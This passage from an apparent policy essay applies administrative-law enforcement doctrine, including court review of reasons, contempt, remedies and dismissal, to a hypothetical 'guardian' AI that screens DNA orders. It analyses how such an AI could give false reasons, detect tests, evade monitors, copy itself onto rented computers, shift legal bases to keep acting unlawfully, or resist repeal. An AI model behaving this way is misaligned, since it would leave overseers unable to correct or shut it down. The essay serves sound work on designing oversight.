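Courts find it easier to review an act when they have the delegate's reasons for it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. It relied on older court decisions that, according to the Supreme Court, did not support it, and then offered other grounds in court. The justices held that they could uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency had given when it made the decision. (The commission later reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court accepted it.)

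The reasons also have to be adequate. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a safety agency had dropped a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it expected manufacturers to install belts that people would detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags instead.

*Chenery* would be a useful rule for a guardian, which should have to record its reasons before it acts. Otherwise it could block an order on a guess and find a plausible justification once the laboratory complained. But the recorded reasons may not be the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. He said the question would help enforce voting rights, but internal documents indicated that he had decided to add it before he looked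 for a reason.

Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, writes that a judge deciding whether an agency's excuses are genuine is "flying almost blind", because agencies are complex and courts rarely let plaintiffs demand agencies' internal files. In a follow-up, Parrillo (2019) found that the central problem in compliance disputes was the judge's lack of information about why an agency was falling short.

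Reviewers can check an AI's stated reasons by rerunning its decisions with the facts changed, which is impossible with an official. If the guardian's stated reason for blocking an order is that the sequence resembles smallpox, reviewers can give a frozen copy of the guardian the same order without the resemblance. If the copy still blocks it, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The test could fail if the copy recognizes it as a test, and reviewers would need biologists to construct a fair comparison.

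### Relief for one laboratory or for all

A court that finds a breach must decide whom its order will protect. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States, and three district judges blocked the order for the whole country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges generally lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may go no further than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued.

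The limit has exceptions. People can sometimes sue as a class, and the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. The justices left open whether this means setting a rule aside for everyone. *Universal Vacatur in Transition*, a March 2026 article by the law firm Blank Rome, reports that a handful of lower courts had considered the question since *CASA* and kept the broad remedy. But the Act doesn't cover the president, and it wouldn't cover a guardian run by a private company.

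Suppose the guardian misreads "dangerous" and wrongly blocks 1,000 laboratories, of which 20 sue and win. Under the rule in *CASA*, it might have to release only those 20 laboratories' orders and could keep blocking the other 980. Parrillo notes that several human agencies already do something similar, regularly declining to apply a court's view of the law to people outside the case, and that the practice has a substantial claim to be legitimate.

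The drafters could require the guardian to apply every ruling on its mandate to all orders. One software update might do this in a day, whereas an agency would have to retrain thousands of staff. But a judge's mistake would spread just as fast. If a judge wrongly held that a class of sequences was harmless, every buyer in the world could order those sequences. It would be safer to send disputes about the mandate's meaning to one specialized court, with a quick appeal.

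### Why agencies obey courts

A court can hold a party in contempt for disobeying an order, then fine or jail it until it complies. This works well on companies. When the Russian investment group Alfa refused to carry out an agreement, a federal judge set fines of $100,000 a day, doubling every month, and Alfa complied in under two weeks.

Parrillo searched thousands of court opinions and docket sheets to find out whether the same thing happens to federal agencies. He found 82 cases in which a court held an agency or official in contempt, but almost no punishment. Higher courts blocked every attempt to fine an agency except for three small fines that nobody appealed. Judges jailed an official, or credibly threatened to, in only four cases, and nobody spent more than a few hours in custody. In 1951 the secretary of commerce came within two days of jail before Supreme Court justices intervened.

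Agencies mostly obeyed anyway. Parrillo attributes this to a strong norm among officials of complying with court orders, and to the shame of a contempt finding. He quotes a report that managers at the EPA took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". The Justice Department's lawyers, who represent most agencies, also have reputations to protect with judges they face repeatedly.

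Officials also know that courts rely on other people to carry out their orders. The US Marshals Service is required by statute to enforce court judgments, but it belongs to the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss its leaders. Parrillo found no sign that a president had called off the marshals in any of the cases he studied. He warned, however, that shame works only while disobedience looks rare and officials care what those who condemn it think. If politics became polarized enough, members of a party might no longer find it shameful when their own side is held in contempt.

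### Court orders in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has put this system under strain. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the administration's first 15 months. District judges found that it had violated an order in at least 31 policy lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Judges also found more than 250 violations in individual immigration cases. Former judges and scholars could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent president.

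Other counts are broadly similar, though they measure different things. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025, since updated), a study by the legal site Just Security, lists 32 cases of noncompliance in the administration's first year and at least 740 more among immigrants' challenges to their detention. According to Truthout's summary of a July 2025 *Washington Post* analysis, people had accused the administration of defying or frustrating court oversight in 57 of the 165 cases it had lost. This rate is probably higher because it counts accusations, which are weaker evidence than judges' findings.

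The government denies that it defies courts. A White House spokeswoman told the Associated Press that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would keep complying with lawful ones. In court, the government's lawyers have usually argued that the disputed act fell outside the order. A conservative legal advocate said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". Higher courts sided with the administration, at least in part, in 15 of the 31 lawsuits. They found, for example, that a California judge had probably exceeded her authority when she required bond hearings for detained immigrants nationwide.

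Those victories suggest that some of the orders were wrong, but a party normally has to follow an order until a higher court lifts it. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. Accusations of disobedience were also common before 2025. Parrillo found that litigants had asked judges to hold agencies in contempt about once a week since 1990, but judges rarely did.

Some judges have responded with publicity. In Minnesota, where the government sent 3,000 immigration agents, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz called senior officials to testify and publicized the number of orders the administration had violated, according to Just Security. By Parrillo's reasoning this is risky, because it shames the officials involved but also shows others how common disobedience has become. Contempt cases were still under way in autumn 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge again holds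 admin in contempt over deportation*, reported a new contempt finding in September. Days later, most judges on an appeals court seemed inclined to let a criminal contempt inquiry continue over flights that took more than 100 Venezuelans to a Salvadoran prison, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026).

A guardian AI has no legal career or reputation to lose, and nobody can jail it. It might also need no staff. A minister who wants to ignore a judgment needs clerks, police officers and bank employees to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. A guardian could rely on copies of itself, which would all have the same training. The drafters could address this by having people carry out the guardian's decisions. For example, the guardian could tell a DNA company to block a customer's order, and the company's employees would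 do so, knowing that a court order overrides the guardian's decision. This works only if the guardian cannot block the customer's order itself, for instance by controlling the company's machines.

### Undoing the harm after the tariff ruling

The government collected more than $130 billion in tariffs before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency statute did not authorize them. Justice Kavanaugh noted in his dissent that the majority gave no instructions about refunds, and he expected the process to be a mess. Importers had to recover their money through the customs agency and a specialized trade court.

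A refund to an importer also doesn't reach everyone who paid, because a shopper who paid more for a toy has no customs receipt to submit. Goldman Sachs estimated that consumers had absorbed 22% of the tariffs' cost through June 2025, and that their share could rise to 67%.

Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The ruling still mattered, because Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The government had read the emergency statute as having no such limits.

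A guardian could change its legal basis much faster. Suppose a court takes three months to rule that it may not read laboratory workers' messages. An hour later it starts asking laboratories for "supporting correspondence" as part of its identity checks on buyers, and challenging that takes another three months. It could spend nearly all its time acting unlawfully while obeying every court order. The drafters could prevent this by requiring a guardian that has lost a case to get approval before it seeks the same result through a different power.

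Money is easy to return, at least in principle, but a search of private messages can't be undone, and a vaccine that arrives a year late doesn't help people who have already died. Courts would need the power to suspend acts like these within hours, before ruling on whether they are lawful.

### Dismissal and budgets

A superior who can dismiss a delegate can enforce limits without waiting for someone to sue. For 90 years, Congress could protect members of some American commissions from dismissal without cause. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for the causes listed in its statute, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members without giving such a cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

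*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise it for him, which lets voters know whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had given the president "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that he must execute (quoted in Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Federal Reserve may still be an exception, since the Court let Lisa Cook stay on as a governor the same day (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

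Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. According to his opinion, as excerpted by Hickman and colleagues, Congress gave independent commissions wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. The president now controls those commissions. If a veto keeps Congress from taking the powers back, Congress can still use its control of the budget as leverage.

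Even control of the budget is less reliable than it looks. Congress can refuse to fund an agency it distrusts, but a president may also refuse to spend money that Congress has provided. By Jacobi and Monast's count, the administration told agencies to withhold or freeze more than $425 billion in its first nine months.

Shutting down a guardian is the equivalent of dismissing an official, and a guardian's budget is largely computing power. Both could be strong controls, since a system without computers can't do anything. But when a president fires an official, a deputy can take over the next morning. Shutdown, like an expiry date, is a credible threat only if something else can take over the screening. Control through the budget would also fail if the guardian could earn money or copy itself onto rented computers.

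*Slaughter* makes it harder to give a guardian an independent overseer in the United States. A commission that could order the guardian to stop would probably exercise executive power, so the president could fire its members. Roberts left open the possibility of independent bodies that only assist Congress. Such a body could read the guardian's records and report on them, but not give it orders. A president who controlled both the guardian and its overseers could use its surveillance against opponents, and might not want to enforce the guardian's limits.

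### Comparing the possible enforcers

| Enforcer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can inspect, retrain or shut down the system | May profit from the guardian or want to hide its failures |
| Regulator | Can inspect without waiting for a complaint | May answer to a president who wants the limits ignored |
| Courts | Are independent and can settle what the mandate means | Are slow, need someone to sue, and rely on others to carry out orders |
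| Laboratories and other users | Notice at once when the guardian blocks an order | Can't see secret searches, and may approve too much |
| Other AI systems | Can check every act at the guardian's own speed | May share its mistakes or let it deceive them |

None of these enforcers could meet all five conditions alone. Only other AI systems could watch every act, and courts are best placed to say what the mandate means. The developer may be the only one that can stop the system quickly, which is a problem if the developer wants it to keep running.

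Users are an appealing choice because an AI can ask them for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. In August 2026, each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another saw only the actions an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The last group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

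| Unrequested act | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when an AI flagged it | Approved under own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven acts | 40% | 46% | 67% |

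People who wrote their own rules blocked only 40% of the overreaching acts, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with an AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. They felt no less in control than the others.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. A call to the airport is harmless, and a user who agrees to it has arguably authorized it. The approval rates in the last column also leave out people who had chosen "never", and the difference from the AI-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the result for private messages is worrying for act (b). These people were letting an assistant read their own messages, whereas a guardian's overseers would be letting the guardian read somebody else's and would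 have much less to lose. The person who approves such a search should therefore have a duty to the person searched, as a judge does when the police ask for a warrant.

Yan also tested an AI classifier that sorted an agent's tools by what they do, so that software could enforce the rules. For absolute bans, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have caught. The test used only the tools' ordinary descriptions, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. A monitor for a guardian would need to do much better against a system that might understand how the monitor works.

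### What the pending US bills would add

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI systems, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

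The evaluators would help with the first condition, because they might see a breach that no outsider could. Liability would help with the second by giving injured people someone to sue, although a biologist who doesn't know about a search still couldn't sue over it. Liability might also miss the worst case, in which the developer intended the search. Approval before release would let officials test a guardian while they could still refuse it, but a guardian can pass that test and start to misread its mandate a year later. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the president. None of the three proposals is designed for an AI with public powers, so a legislature that created such an AI would still have to write its own rules on records, reasons and repeal.

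### Stopping a guardian that can stop everyone else

If the guardian resisted repeal (act (d)), everyone would soon notice and any court would find the legal question easy, so the only question would be whether anyone could stop the guardian.

The night-watchman proposal makes this especially hard, because its system has to block rival superintelligences. Let $G$ be the guardian's strength, $R_i$ the strength of each rival, and $S$ the strength of its overseers. To do its job and still be under control, the guardian needs

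$$G > R_i \text{ for every rival } i, \quad\text{and}\quad S > G.$$

If overseers could stop the guardian by force, anyone who seized their means of doing so would be a rival that the guardian couldn't stop. So a guardian strong enough to stop every possible rival is too strong for its overseers to stop by force.

The overseers could instead hold something that works only on the guardian, such as a key without which its computers won't run. That removes the contradiction, but a thief could use the key too. A dutiful guardian would want to protect the key from thieves, and might suspect that a thief was controlling the overseers.

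The sample mandate is much easier to enforce. The guardian needs knowledge rather than superior force to recognize a dangerous sequence, and if the mandate were repealed, the DNA companies could stop sending the guardian their orders. It could resist only if someone had given it other powers or it had acquired them.

One answer is to require prior approval. The guardian's authority could expire every day unless two officials renew it, so they could stop the guardian by doing nothing. This requires a lock that the guardian can't open and officials who sometimes refuse. The secret court that approves surveillance by American intelligence agencies rejected only 11 of about 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change others. An attacker could also disable the guardian by preventing the officials from renewing its authority.

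Another reply is to divide the power. One system could screen orders, a different one could check its decisions, and people at the DNA companies could carry out the blocks. If each had a 5% chance of going along with unlawful resistance, and the chances were independent, all three would do so with a probability of

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%.$$

Two copies of the same model would not be independent, so different developers should build the two systems. A persuasive system might also sway the people, so they should receive only a short decision in a fixed form, without the guardian's arguments.

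The drafters could also limit what the guardian can do. A system that recognizes dangerous sequences doesn't need to be good at hacking, running a business or changing people's minds, and without those abilities it would have few ways to resist repeal. But a terrorist with a more capable AI might design a pathogen that the guardian doesn't recognize, and the gap would widen as other systems improved. The guardian's overseers would have to decide when to make it more capable, and before each increase they should test whether they can still shut it down. If a guardian has to stop every rival superintelligence, capping its capability defeats the purpose as soon as one rival exceeds the cap.
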